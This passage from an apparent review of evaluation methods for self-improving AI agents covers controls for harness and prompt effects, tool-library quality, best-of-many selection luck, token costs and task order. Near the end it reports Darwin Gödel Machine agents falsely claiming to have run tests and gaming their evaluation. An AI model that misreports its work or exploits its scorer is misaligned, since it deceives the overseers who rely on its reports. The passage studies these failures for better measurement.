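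Checkpoints can also show whether an agent benefits from what it saved. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents five learning episodes in a simulated market and tested them before the first episode and after each one. They compared each agent with a baseline that saved nothing and with a copy of itself without access to its saved files. A method called SkillOpt beat the baseline by 0.763, in the benchmark's own units, on held-out episodes similar to its training, but scored 0.273 below it on episodes with a changed set-up. Removing its saved skills made almost no difference on the held-out episodes overall. SkillBoost, from the same team as the benchmark, beat the baseline by 1.597 on the similar episodes and by 0.537 on the changed ones. Its score dropped by 1.238 without its saved skills, so it was evidently relying on them.

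To measure forgetting, Lin, Liu and colleagues tested the agents after two episodes of one kind and again after three unrelated ones. The baseline agent scored worse the second time in 23.6% of cases, even though it had saved nothing it could forget. Such drops are noise, and a study without a baseline could mistake them for forgetting. SkillOpt's score dropped slightly less often, in 20.8% of cases, but its average loss was 1.454, compared with 0.926 for the baseline. Both the frequency and the average are needed to show that SkillOpt's drops were less common but larger.

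Checkpoints are also needed to show that gains accumulate from round to round. Chen, Zhu and Zheng argue that researchers must score every round on the same held-out tasks, because one good early revision could account for the whole difference between the first agent and the last. Even a steady rise in scores is evidence about only one run. In Chen, Zhu and Zheng's census, 22% of the 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving had run the full loop at least twice and tested the results independently.

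### Testing the tools themselves

An agent may solve its tasks while its tool library fills up with duplicates and faulty code. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *EvolveTool-Bench*, examine the library itself, much as a software company reviews its code. The agent starts with a few supplied tools and works through a series of 11 tasks:

- Three *seed* tasks need only the supplied tools.
- Two *gap* tasks need a tool that does not exist yet.
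- Two *variant* tasks resemble earlier ones, so the agent should reuse a tool instead of writing another.
- One *compose* task requires the agent to combine tools.
- One *regress* task checks whether new tools have broken something that used to work.
- Two *adversarial* tasks contain awkward inputs.

There are nine such series, with 99 tasks in all. Five involve file formats that the researchers invented, so that no model could know them from training. Three involve numerical computation, and one involves requests to a simulated web service.

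Each new tool receives a Tool Quality Score, the average of four parts:

$$\text{TQS} = \tfrac{1}{4}(C + R + G + Q)$$

$C$ is correctness, measured with unit tests that the agent never sees. $R$ is robustness to hostile inputs, and $G$ is generality, which depends on whether the tool gives valid output for new inputs. $Q$ is code quality, including documentation and error handling. The library as a whole receives a health score, the average of six measures:

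| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Reuse | Share of the tasks designed for reuse in which the agent reused a tool |
| Duplication (subtracted from 1) | Share of all pairs of tools that do the same thing |
| Quality gate | Share of tools with a Tool Quality Score of at least 0.5 |
| Tools in use | Share of tools that the agent has used |
| Composability | Share of compose tasks passed |
| Regression (subtracted from 1) | Share of regress tasks failed |

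Kaliyev and Maryanskyy compared four systems. One had only the supplied tools. EvoSkill saved written strategies instead of code, though the version in this test only approximated the original. One-Shot wrote tools without testing them, while ARISE tested and revised its tools before saving them. A language model judged task results to decide when ARISE should build a tool. With a simpler scoring rule, ARISE built none. The overall score in the last column combines task completion, tool quality, library health and two terms that the paper doesn't define.

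| System | Model | Tasks completed (%) | Tools built | Reuse (%) | Library health (%) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied tools only | Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.7 | 0 | 48.1 | 41.4 | 0.518 |
| EvoSkill | Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.2 | 0 | 48.1 | 41.4 | 0.520 |
| One-Shot | Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.7 | 3 | 48.1 | 38.3 | 0.519 |
| ARISE | Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.6 | 22 | 70.4 | 51.7 | 0.603 |
| Supplied tools only | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.7 | 0 | 51.9 | 40.1 | 0.516 |
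| ARISE | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.2 | 13 | 66.7 | 51.2 | 0.612 |

Measures of task success and library quality gave conflicting results. With Sonnet 4, ARISE had the healthiest library but completed the fewest tasks, three fewer than the agent that built no tools. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy attribute this to the extra work of building tools, but they report no significance tests, and a difference of three tasks out of 99 could easily be chance. The healthier library brought no visible benefit within 11 tasks, though this doesn't show that good libraries do harm. A healthier library might help over hundreds of tasks, but the benchmark doesn't test that.

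ARISE's lead on the overall score warrants some caution because Kaliyev also wrote ARISE. Tool quality makes up a fifth of the overall score, and an agent that builds no tools presumably gets zero for it. If so, most of ARISE's lead with Sonnet 4 (0.068 of 0.085) comes from having built any tools. The abstract mentions differences of up to 18% in library health, but that figure matches the spread in overall scores, while library health ranges more widely, from 38.3% to 51.7%.

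The scores of individual tools are more informative. ARISE's tools had passed the tests the system wrote for them, but their Tool Quality Scores averaged 0.34 to 0.35, well below 0.5, the benchmark's threshold for acceptable quality. Correctness was the weakest part of the score because the hidden tests caught faults that the system's own tests had missed. A system that accepts tools based on tests it wrote itself can therefore let a lot of faulty code into its library.

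### What counts of tools and edits leave out

Researchers can easily count saved tools, accepted edits and lines of notes, and these counts nearly always rise. They measure how much the agent produces, but an agent can build a large library and use almost none of it, as LEGO-Prover did.

Agents that propose similar numbers of changes can also have very different results. On the game Hero, Xu and colleagues recorded 397 proposed changes by AHE and 383 by HyperAgents. AHE closed 47.5% of its headroom on unseen instances, while HyperAgents got worse by 1.7%. Repeats of earlier changes made up 46.1% of AHE's proposals and 67.6% of HyperAgents'. Correcting a bad rule and adding another one also each count as one change.

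Longer notes are not a reliable sign of improvement either. In Lin, Liu and colleagues' trading experiment, the saved skills grew longer under every skill-writing method, but SkillX and SkillGrad ended up performing slightly worse than the agent that saved nothing. SkillOpt had the shortest skills and the second-largest overall gain.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng reject even a count of *accepted* changes as evidence that the final system is better, because the test each change passed may not measure the ability that matters. They cite a robotics study in which changes to the robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, yet the robot never completed the task it was meant to learn.

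## How much of the gain comes from the prompt and the harness

An agent's scores can rise even when its tool library is faulty or nearly unused. In those cases something else must have raised the scores, and the obvious candidates are the instructions and software that researchers add so that the agent can build tools.

### Why a before-and-after comparison is not enough

Suppose a researcher tests the spreadsheet agent with a plain prompt, then tells it to build tools and tests it again a few sessions later. The agent now gets nine files right instead of six. The saved script may be the reason, but other things changed too. To write a script for general use, the agent had to look at several files first, work out what they had in common and run its code on an example. Those steps would help with the current files even if the software deleted the script afterwards. The instruction also reminded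 the model that it could run code. The researcher may also have moved the model to different software so that it could save and load programs, and that software may handle crashes better.

The difference between the two tests is the sum of these effects:

$$\text{gain} = g_{\text{harness}} + g_{\text{instruction}} + g_{\text{building}} + g_{\text{keeping}}$$

Only the last term measures what the saved tools contributed to later work. *Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes scoring tool-making agents mainly on their final tasks as "black box" evaluation, because the scores make it hard to tell what caused the results.

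A single line of instruction can have a large effect. In *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026), a "developer" model has to build a complete agent. In a controlled test on telecom tasks, a one-line hint to sort requests by intent and review tool calls raised the developer's score from 31% to 67%. An agent that worked out such a line from its own failures and saved it would have modified itself. But if researchers gave the line to the tool-building agent and not to the baseline, they would credit the tools with a gain that came from their own hint.

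Instructions matter so much partly because models often leave available tools unused. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), a simple classifier could predict from a model's internal activations whether a tool was necessary, even when the model then failed to call one. The researchers used this prediction to write the opening of the model's reply, which balanced accuracy and efficiency better than prompting alone or asking the model to reason first. A plain instruction might bring out some of the same unused ability, though less reliably.

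*Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) reports that models similarly neglected libraries that people had written for real software. The prompt only asked models to use the library and write little code, and in 24% of trials they never opened it. When the researchers kept the same library but raised the reasoning effort from low to high, the pass rate rose from 51.4% to 84.5%, and the model Luna read 15 library files instead of 2.

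### Building tools and throwing them away

*Tool-Creating LLM Agents Gain Little from Keeping Their Tools* (Suppa and Kopčan, 2026) isolates the value of keeping tools by comparing two versions of an agent. Both build tools in the same way, but one keeps them for later tasks, while the software discards the other's. Both versions benefit from whatever planning and testing goes into building a tool, so a difference between them should come from the saved tools.

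Suppa and Kopčan ran this comparison with four models on two benchmarks. BigCodeBench-Hard has 148 Python programming tasks that require functions from existing software packages. In the 50 tasks of $\tau^2$-airline, an agent handles a simulated customer's flight bookings and has to follow the airline's rules. A library might fail only because the agent cannot find the right tool in it, so they also varied the search method. One variant compared embeddings, as Voyager did, and another accounted for how tools depend on one another.

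Keeping the tools made no consistent difference. Across ten comparisons, the median effect was a gain of 0.4 percentage points and the mean was a loss of 0.4, and individual results ranged from a loss of 9.5 to a gain of 6.0. In every paired significance test Suppa and Kopčan ran, the p-value was at least 0.09, so chance alone would produce a difference that large at least 9% of the time. On BigCodeBench-Hard, all eight conditions scored within two points of one another, or about three tasks.

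On $\tau^2$-airline, the agent that built and discarded tools did much better than the model working directly, by 18 points. Suppa and Kopčan broke this gain down with comparison runs in the same harness:

| Source of the gain | Percentage points | Tasks out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent harness itself | 10 | 5 |
| A plain instruction to use the available tools | 6 | 3 |
| The procedure for creating tools | 2 | 1 |
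| Total | 18 | 9 |

This agent discarded its tools, so none of the 18-point gain can come from a saved library. A before-and-after study of a tool-building agent would have shown a gain of about this size, and researchers could easily have credited the library. Suppa and Kopčan conclude that creating tools helps agents use abilities they already have. They recommend that every study of tool-making report a create-and-discard run and a baseline in the same harness.

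The gains are too small to support exact shares. The two points from creating tools represent a single task, and the six points from the instruction represent three tasks. The shares may also depend on the order in which researchers add the parts, since the same instruction might help more or less in a poorer harness.

Any one comparison between keeping and discarding the tools could also easily miss a true benefit of three or four points. If keeping the tools changed the result on 15% of tasks, about as often for the better as for the worse, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.5 points on 50 tasks and 3.2 points on 148. Ten comparisons with a median difference near zero make a large benefit on these benchmarks unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one.

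Both benchmarks also consist of short tasks, so a library is unlikely to help much. The airline agent already has tools for looking up and changing bookings, and most programming tasks in BigCodeBench-Hard are small enough for a capable model to solve by writing new code.

Accuracy also doesn't measure cost. An agent that discards its tools has to write them again whenever it needs them, so it would lose the savings that Chen and colleagues and Kujanpää and colleagues measured on repetitive jobs.

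Carrying work forward can matter more on longer projects. In *Harness-of-Harness* (2026), GPT-5.5 in the coding harness Codex built 45 computer games over three rounds each. The average score was 71.5 out of 100 for the full system and 63.7 when a round could not start from the earlier round's files. The loss varied widely, with Hotline Heist falling from 62.8 to 35.2 and Dungeon Shop only from 65.1 to 64.0. Because these files were the unfinished games themselves, the result shows that it helps to continue a project instead of starting it again, but it is little evidence of whether a saved tool helps with a different project.

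### Starting from a bare agent

Gains are hard to interpret when the starting agent is very simple, because such an agent can improve a great deal just by adding features that well-made agents already have. In a hypothetical example, a bare agent solves 20% of its tasks at first and 50% after many rounds of self-modification, while the same model in a standard harness solves 45%. The first 25 points of that 30-point gain only bring the agent level with a harness that the researchers could have installed at the start.

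This objection applies to SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which began at 17% and 20% on their subsets of SWE-bench Verified, because both agents built file-editing tools like those that coding harnesses already had. *OpenHands* (2024), an open platform for software agents, came with functions for editing a file from a given line and for scrolling through it. Its developers adapted the editing functions from two earlier programs, SWE-Agent and Aider, and left out tools for things that models could already do, such as reading a table with a common Python package.

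The self-modifying agents deserve some credit for identifying what they lacked and writing code that worked. But designs for editing tools were public before these experiments, so the base models may have learned about them in training. Rebuilding a known design is also easier than improving on the best existing one, which an agent would have to do to keep gaining once it caught up.

*Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes an agent that writes its own tools, of both kinds, while it works on a software problem. One tool replaces, inserts or deletes code in a file, and another searches directories and displays the code around each match. A standard harness might include either, and an agent can get the same search results by combining ordinary commands. But the agent also wrote an analyser for MARC files, which hold library catalogue records, because one problem involved them. A general-purpose harness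 probably wouldn't include that, so if such a tool raised the score, the gain would not come from adding something a standard harness already has.

The standard features change how an agent works as well as how often it succeeds, so it is hard to guess how much of a gain they explain. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) tested each of four models with a full set of tools and with only bash, the command line. With only bash, all four models made fewer repeat patches to files they had already edited. For the largest Nemotron-3 model, these fell from 4.6 to 1.5 per task. On Terminal-Bench, the models created or replaced whole files more often when they had only bash. According to the study, ready-made tools simplify each action but often add steps and repairs.

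Researchers can address this problem by also reporting results for the same base model in a good existing harness. Better still, they can start the self-modification from that harness. In the one hyperagent test that started from a working grader, the gain was only 0.04.

### What it costs to call a tool

The harness added ten points in the airline experiment, but a harness can also lower a score. To find out why, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (a different team from the one behind hyperagents) separated tool use into its components in *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026). They gave models ready-made tools, so the study doesn't directly test tool building, but an agent has to call its own tools in the same way.

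The study used two sets of questions. GSM8K consists of school-level maths problems, for which the model had a calculator. HotpotQA questions require facts from several passages, and the model could search and read sentences, compare values and calculate. The researchers also made versions with distracting text, such as background on the same topic that does not help with the answer. They then tested each model under four conditions, each of which adds one component:

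1. The model reasons step by step in ordinary text, without tools.
2. The prompt uses the strict format of tool calling, but there are no tools to call.
3. The model can call tools, but each call returns a placeholder instead of a result.
4. The tools work.

The difference between the first and last conditions then splits into three parts:

$$\text{Acc}_4 - \text{Acc}_1 = \underbrace{(\text{Acc}_2 - \text{Acc}_1)}_{\text{format}} + \underbrace{(\text{Acc}_3 - \text{Acc}_2)}_{\text{calling protocol}} + \underbrace{(\text{Acc}_4 - \text{Acc}_3)}_{\text{tool execution}}$$

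The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Condition | GSM8K: Qwen3-4B | GSM8K: Qwen3-32B | GSM8K: GPT-4.1-mini | HotpotQA: Qwen3-4B | HotpotQA: Qwen3-32B | HotpotQA: GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 85.4 | 91.4 | 90.7 | 74.8 | 84.2 | 87.1 |
| Tool-calling format only | 84.8 | 78.6 | 86.8 | 70.9 | 84.0 | 85.7 |
| Tools that return a placeholder | 30.6 | 50.9 | 48.8 | 56.7 | 82.1 | 84.9 |
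| Working tools | 52.1 | 75.8 | 76.6 | 72.3 | 83.0 | 86.4 |

All three models did best without tools on both sets. For Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, the format lowered the score by 12.8 points and the calling protocol lowered it by another 27.6. The calculator's results raised it by 24.8, leaving a net loss of 15.6 points. Zhang and colleagues call the loss from the protocol a "tool-use tax". On HotpotQA, the net losses were only 0.6 to 2.5 points.

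The protocol's share is probably too large. A calculator that never returns a number makes a sum harder to solve, so the third condition measures the harm from a broken tool as well as the burden of making calls. Any such harm also inflates the gain from tool execution, because a working calculator removes it. A safer measure combines the two parts by comparing working tools directly with the format-only condition. On GSM8K, that difference is −2.8 points for Qwen3-32B, −10.2 for GPT-4.1-mini and −32.8 for Qwen3-4B. Most of Qwen3-32B's loss therefore came from the format, while nearly all of Qwen3-4B's came from using the calculator.

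The distracting text, which the study presents as a stress test of tool use, doesn't explain the loss either. On the original GSM8K problems, without the distracting text, models with tools scored 16.4 to 39.8 points lower than those without. These gaps were slightly larger than the average gaps when problems with distracting text were included.

When the two Qwen models used tools on GSM8K, their most common error was making too few successful tool calls to finish the calculation. When the calculator returned the correct final answer, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 52.1% to 89.2%. Zhang and colleagues trained a small program to decide, whenever the agent was about to answer, whether it should take another step first. On a separate test set, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 50.6% to 69.1%. Adding a reflection step after each calculation brought it to 74.9%, still below the 82.6% the model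 scored without tools.

The calculator could add little because these models can already do school arithmetic. Of the GSM8K questions that a model answered correctly with working tools but not with placeholders, it also solved 89.6% to 95.4% by ordinary reasoning. The placeholder problem inflates these figures too, but they fit the results of Lou and colleagues, whose strongest web agents gained much more from human-written tools than from model-written ones.

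The strongest current models may not show such large losses. The study used two small open models and GPT-4.1-mini, and newer models have had much more training in calling tools. The kind of task also matters. A model can add up a grocery bill without tools, but it has to call the booking system to change a flight, which may be why the harness helped in one study and hurt in the other.

Changing the format alone moved one model's score by almost 13 points. So if a self-improving agent revises how it calls its tools, its score may change because of the new format, regardless of what the tools contain.

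### Controls that separate the effects

Each explanation needs its own comparison run, and some of these runs are harder to set up than they look. Capable agents write programs during ordinary work, so leaving the instruction to build tools out of the prompt isn't enough to test what tools add. In *CUAWright* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol carried out tasks on a computer desktop and had a workspace where it could save files. It saved at least one program in 84.8% of tasks and ran about a quarter of its 776 programs more than once. For one task, it wrote a program that combined all the image files into a single picture so that it could look for medical records in all of them at once. A control without tool-building therefore has to prevent the agent from saving programs, or at least count the ones it saves.

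A library can also help for reasons unrelated to its content. It lengthens the prompt, reminds the model that tools exist and may encourage it to divide up its work. Researchers can control for these effects by giving the model an irrelevant library. *LAGO* (2026) comes close to this control. Its system divides software problems into parts and keeps reusable "options" in a library. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the system solved 30 with its library, 28 when the researchers shuffled the content of the reused options, and 24 with the library turned off. Taken at face value, four of the six additional tasks were due to something other than the right content. But the margin of error on the score without a library is about 14 percentage points, or seven tasks, so the result is inconclusive.

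A run in the same harness without revisions shows whether the revisions helped. If the starting agent is bare, however, both runs start from the same poor harness, so a comparison with a standard harness is needed to account for the weak start. All the runs in the table also need the same tasks, base model and computing budget as the full run.

| Control | How it differs from the full run | What it rules out if the full agent still does clearly better |
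|---|---|---|
| Same harness without revision | The software restores the original prompt, tools and files after every session | The starting harness or an easier set of later tasks produced the whole gain |
| No building | The agent may revise its notes and instructions but cannot write or save programs | Revised text was enough without any tools |
| Build and discard | The agent builds tools as usual, and the software deletes them after each task | The planning, testing and extra attention involved in building produced the gain |
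| Library written by someone else | The agent receives a similar number of tools for the same kind of task, written by people or another model | Any competent library would have helped as much |
| Irrelevant library | The agent receives a library of the same size and format, made for unrelated tasks | A longer prompt or a reminder to use tools was enough |

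## Gains from selection, extra computation and flawed scoring

A self-improving system usually produces many versions of an agent, and researchers report the best one, whose score is partly luck. Searching for that version also takes computation that the agent could have used on the tasks. An improver that optimizes for a score may also raise it without making the agent better. Each of these effects can make scores rise even when researchers have controlled for the prompt and the harness.

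### The best of twenty variants

Suppose an improver writes twenty variants of an agent and none of its changes has any effect, so each variant truly solves 50% of tasks. Researchers test every variant on 100 tasks. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

or 5 points. The highest of twenty such scores lies, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The best variant should therefore score about 50 + 1.87 × 5 ≈ 59%. On 100 fresh tasks it should fall back to about 50%, because its luck doesn't carry over.

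A chart of the best score so far would look like steady learning, rising on average from 50% after one variant to 56% after five, 58% after ten and 59% after twenty. Smaller tests exaggerate this apparent improvement. With only ten tasks per variant, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's first test of each new agent, the best of twenty would score about 79%.

Real variants differ in ability, so a winner's lead usually reflects both ability and luck. If the true success rates in the example varied by as much as the measurement error, the best variant would score about 63%, and roughly half of its 13-point lead would remain in a new test.

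That test has to use tasks that played no part in any choice. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026; not the Voyager team) split the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for revising the harness, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. When they revised and scored the harness on the same tasks, the method AHE raised the average success rate of three models from 67.6% to 69.7%. On the 34 held-out tasks, the average was 63.2% before and after. A test of 34 tasks could miss a gain of a few points, and ten tasks are too few to pick the best harness reliably, but the result gives no sign of a general improvement.

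Testing the twenty variants again on the same 100 tasks would also expose a lucky winner, but not a variant that works only on those tasks. For agents that learn as they go, researchers have to repeat the whole learning process, because early luck affects what the agent saves and how it handles later tasks. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran two memory methods, ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, three times each on websites built for testing. Agent Workflow Memory saves step-by-step procedures from successful tasks. On 180 tasks involving GitLab, a site for software projects, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. Memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons and reduced it in five. Three runs give only a rough estimate of variation, but the direction is fairly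 consistent. ReasoningBank's average gain on the benchmark WebArena was 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

Researchers who repeat an experiment and publish only the best run add another round of selection. If they report every run, including abandoned ones, readers can see how many runs the best one was chosen from. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* that a plain web agent can beat an agent with memory in one run and lose to it in the next, so a single run could make either agent look better.

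### What the same tokens could have bought

An agent that revises itself uses tokens to read old trajectories, propose changes and test them. In an equal-budget comparison, researchers give a plain agent the same number of tokens to use entirely on the tasks. Extra attempts can help a lot. If an agent solves a task half the time and a test can recognise a correct solution, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.5^5$, or about 97%. In practice the gain is smaller because an agent tends to repeat its mistakes.

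Wang and colleagues compared four ways of using five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved across three models. Without tests, the agent has to choose its own final answer, while with tests, a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passes.

| Use of the budget | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 68.2 | 67.6 |
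| Five separate attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Revising one harness for all tasks (AHE) | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Revising a separate harness for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Revising the harness never ranked first. Wang and colleagues also report a wider gap with tests, 82.0% for separate attempts and 69.7% for AHE, but the table is the fairer comparison because these figures compare the best of five attempts with a single attempt under the revised harness.

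It still leaves out that the agent can reuse a revised harness on later tasks without repeating the computation used to revise it, while extra attempts need the same computation every time. This is an advantage only if the harness helps with those later tasks, and it didn't help on the 34 held-out ones.

Games produced the opposite result. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent must work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a budget of 2,000 actions and a well-made harness. The average score was 43.3 when the harness stayed fixed, 59.3 when the agent could revise its memory, and 77.5 when it could also write skills and tools. The agent with all of these abilities beat the fixed harness on 19 of the 25 games. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the three scores were 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2. Wang and colleagues suggest that the games leave more room for improvement,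 require more adaptation and give more detailed feedback than the terminal tasks. The experiment shows that revising the harness can be a better use of a budget than retrying. Because the agents revised their harness separately for each game, it doesn't show whether a revised harness would help with a different game.

Hajimiri and colleagues used the extra tokens for longer attempts rather than more attempts. They tested three methods that save workflows, code or lessons between web tasks, and allowed these agents up to ten steps per task. They allowed a plain agent fifteen steps and removed duplicated text from the pages it read. With Gemini 3 Flash, the plain agent solved 44.8% of tasks using 73,600 tokens per task, while the other agents solved 39.3% to 41.0% using 82,600 to 107,300. The plain agent also did best with the other two models, although with GPT-5.4-mini it used more tokens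 than two of the other three agents.

Much of the extra computation that memory requires comes from reading it. On shopping tasks, a plain agent limited to ten steps used 48,000 tokens per task. Agent Workflow Memory used about 6,300 tokens to produce workflows and added about 16,500 to the agent's ordinary work, largely because the workflows made every prompt longer.

The extra steps don't fully explain the plain agent's success. With ten steps and unedited pages, it still averages about 41.4% across the four websites, level with the best of the three memory methods. For this model, saved material brought no visible benefit even before the budgets were equal. Hajimiri and colleagues note that their tasks are mostly self-contained, so there was little worth remembering from one task to the next.

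### The RSI Tax

Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, measure the cost of recursive self-improvement, or RSI, directly. Their "tax" is the number of tokens a system spends on proposing, testing and writing updates, including updates that it then rejects. Reading a saved note during a task counts as part of the task. They write

$$N_{\text{total}} = N_{\text{task}} + N_{\text{RSI}} \qquad\qquad \rho_{\text{RSI}} = \frac{N_{\text{RSI}}}{N_{\text{task}}}$$

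where $\rho_{\text{RSI}}$ is the tax rate. At a rate of 100%, improving the agent costs as much as using it.

The experiment compared a static agent with five methods that learn. ReasoningBank, EvoSkill, Meta-Harness and RRSI already existed. The fifth, Simple Reflection with Notes (SRN), was a deliberately simple baseline. After every four tasks, the model reads excerpts from recent failures and rewrites a single note of at most 2,048 tokens. SRN doesn't generate competing versions or test the note before using it.

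Every method ran with two models on 105 software tasks and 89 terminal tasks, for a total of 2,328 scored attempts. The software tasks formed seven series of fifteen, and agents lost their saved material between series. Each attempt was scored before the agent could learn from the task. The table gives accuracy, with total tokens in millions in brackets.

| Method | Software: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Software: GPT-6 Luna | Terminal: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Terminal: GPT-6 Luna |
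|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 43.8% (488) | 38.1% (180) | 69.7% (186) | 66.3% (79) |
| ReasoningBank | 40.0% (521) | 37.1% (191) | 69.7% (199) | 67.4% (85) |
| Meta-Harness | 45.7% (977) | 40.0% (496) | 77.5% (763) | 65.2% (318) |
| EvoSkill | 41.0% (1,167) | 40.0% (612) | 71.9% (899) | 68.5% (359) |
| RRSI | 44.8% (1,093) | 39.0% (574) | 74.2% (606) | 61.8% (454) |
| SRN | 48.6% (493) | 41.0% (157) | 78.7% (215) | 68.5% (87) |

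SRN had the highest accuracy in three settings and tied with EvoSkill in the fourth. On average, it used 65.6% fewer tokens than Meta-Harness, 68.2% fewer than RRSI and 71.0% fewer than EvoSkill. It used 3.6% more tokens than the static agent.

Testing made up 74.8% of the tax for Meta-Harness, 78.1% for EvoSkill and 93.6% for RRSI. On the terminal tasks with DeepSeek, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest its older versions and 182 million on the tasks. Some tests could not have changed anything. For example, Meta-Harness used about 604,000 tokens to test a replacement when it already had a perfect score on its practice tasks and its acceptance rule required a strictly higher one. In every method except SRN, which put every note into later prompts, between 23.7% and 63.6% of the tax went on material that the agent never used again.

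The token savings are large in all four settings, so repeated runs would probably not reverse them. The accuracy results are less certain because Zhang and colleagues ran each method once, in one task order, and SRN never led the best of the three token-heavy methods by more than three tasks. The experiment is good evidence that a note that uses few tokens can do as well as an elaborate search on such tasks, but weak evidence that it does better.

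Some of the waste also came from adapting the methods to a stream. EvoSkill normally tests its skills on a fixed set of tasks, but here the set kept changing, so the software had to retest old skills. The tax in tokens may also overstate the cost in money. About 98% of the tax for EvoSkill and Meta-Harness was text that the model read, and providers often charge less for text that a model has read before.

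A longer stream of tasks could favour the methods that use more tokens on revisions. On the terminal tasks with DeepSeek, Meta-Harness used 30 million fewer tokens than SRN on the tasks themselves, but 578 million more on revisions. At that rate, it would need about 1,700 tasks to save the extra 578 million tokens, assuming it made no further revisions after the first 89 tasks.

### The order of the tasks

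The spreadsheet agent cleaned six files correctly in its first session, eight in its second and nine in its third. If a copy that starts every session from the original harness, with no memory, got six, eight and eight on the same files, its improvement would come from easier files, because it cannot learn between sessions. Easier files would then account for two thirds of the agent's improvement.

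Ye and colleagues used such a control and found that their web tasks, in the usual order, tended to get harder. On two of the three task sequences they plotted, the success rate of the agent without memory started at about 75% and fell below 40% after task 150. Agents with memory could therefore save sound lessons from the easy tasks before reaching the hard ones. Earlier experiments with these methods had used the same order.

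When Ye and colleagues shuffled the WebArena tasks, ReasoningBank's average gain of 1.5 points became a loss of 4.5 points. Shuffling doesn't change the tasks' overall difficulty, so the agent without memory provides the same baseline for every order. Performance fell significantly in six of eight comparisons across two benchmarks and two shuffled orders.

Some of the saved advice was impossible to follow. For example, the memories often included advice to connect directly to a website's software, although the agent could use only a browser. The researchers recovered 31% of the loss by giving the memory writer more information about the environment and the grading, but the rest remains unexplained.

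Other methods may be less sensitive to order. *EASE* (2026) tested a skill-management method on the same 120 simulated household tasks in six different orders. Success rates ranged from 54.2% to 57.5%, a difference of four tasks.

Near-copies of a task are harder to detect. If two tasks differ only in a name or a date, an agent with memory can repeat its earlier solution without having learned anything general. *Evo-Memory* (2025) found that one method gained more on datasets whose tasks resembled one another (the correlation was 0.72 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Comparing the agent to one without memory shows that memory helped, but not whether the agent copied earlier solutions. Shuffling the tasks doesn't remove the near-copies. Researchers can keep all versions of a task on the same side of the split between practice and test, or report results on practice and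 test tasks separately. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) does the latter and treats larger gains on the tasks the agent's tips came from as expected. Those gains are still useful to a company whose work is repetitive.

### Leaked answers and gamed scores

A score is also misleading if the agent can get the answers from its training data, from files it can open or from the feedback it receives. Simhadri (2026) gives a mild example in *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, where a version of Reflexion stopped retrying as soon as its answer matched the answer key. Accuracy on HotPotQA rose from 38.3% to 46.0%, but the agent used about five times as many tokens. Simhadri describes the accuracy as optimistic because an agent in ordinary use has no answer key to check against. Using correct answers on practice tasks is legitimate.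 EvoSkill's original improver is allowed to see them, although Zhang, Li and Wang withheld them in their comparison. The score becomes misleading when researchers then test the agent on the same tasks.

A self-improving system can also exploit a weakness in the scoring. In one test of the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents sometimes falsely claimed to have run tests on their code, and the system developed ways to detect such claims. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the system also engaged in "objective hacking" in some cases, manipulating the evaluation without solving the problem. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that the system alternates between modifying agents and scoring them on tasks. The search treats a change that exploits the scorer the same as one that makes the agent better, so this can happen without any intention to cheat.

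Before anyone optimises for a score, a high score is good evidence of ability, because solving the tasks is the main way to get one. An improver with access to the score can try many changes, and the acceptance rule keeps whatever raises it. After many rounds, a high score may reflect ability, luck or a flaw in the scorer, and you can't tell which from the score alone. The more variants the search tries, the more likely it is to find a flaw or select a lucky winner.

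A second scorer can help if it stays outside the code that the agent can edit and plays no part in selection. If the visible score rises while the hidden one stays flat, the improvement is probably not real. The second scorer also has to check the work in a different way. Fresh tasks can show that a gain came from luck, but if the same flawed program marks them, the same trick will still earn a high score. In their survey, Chen, Wang and Qu observe that stronger checks go with stronger demonstrated self-improvement, with formal proof checkers the strongest check and a model's assessment of its own work the weakest.

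### Credit for the search and the scorer

Evolutionary systems are designed to work by selection: most variants fail, and the search keeps the few that succeed. If the final agent beats the first on a fresh test, the improvement is real however many variants failed along the way. But this doesn't show that the agent is good at improving agents, because random edits combined with a reliable test would also produce a better agent eventually. The improvement is due to the search and its scorer as well as to the agent.

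People designed the search procedure in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues exclude it from self-improvement, which they define as changes to the agent's own code only. Yet most of the gain disappeared when they removed the search's archive of earlier agents.

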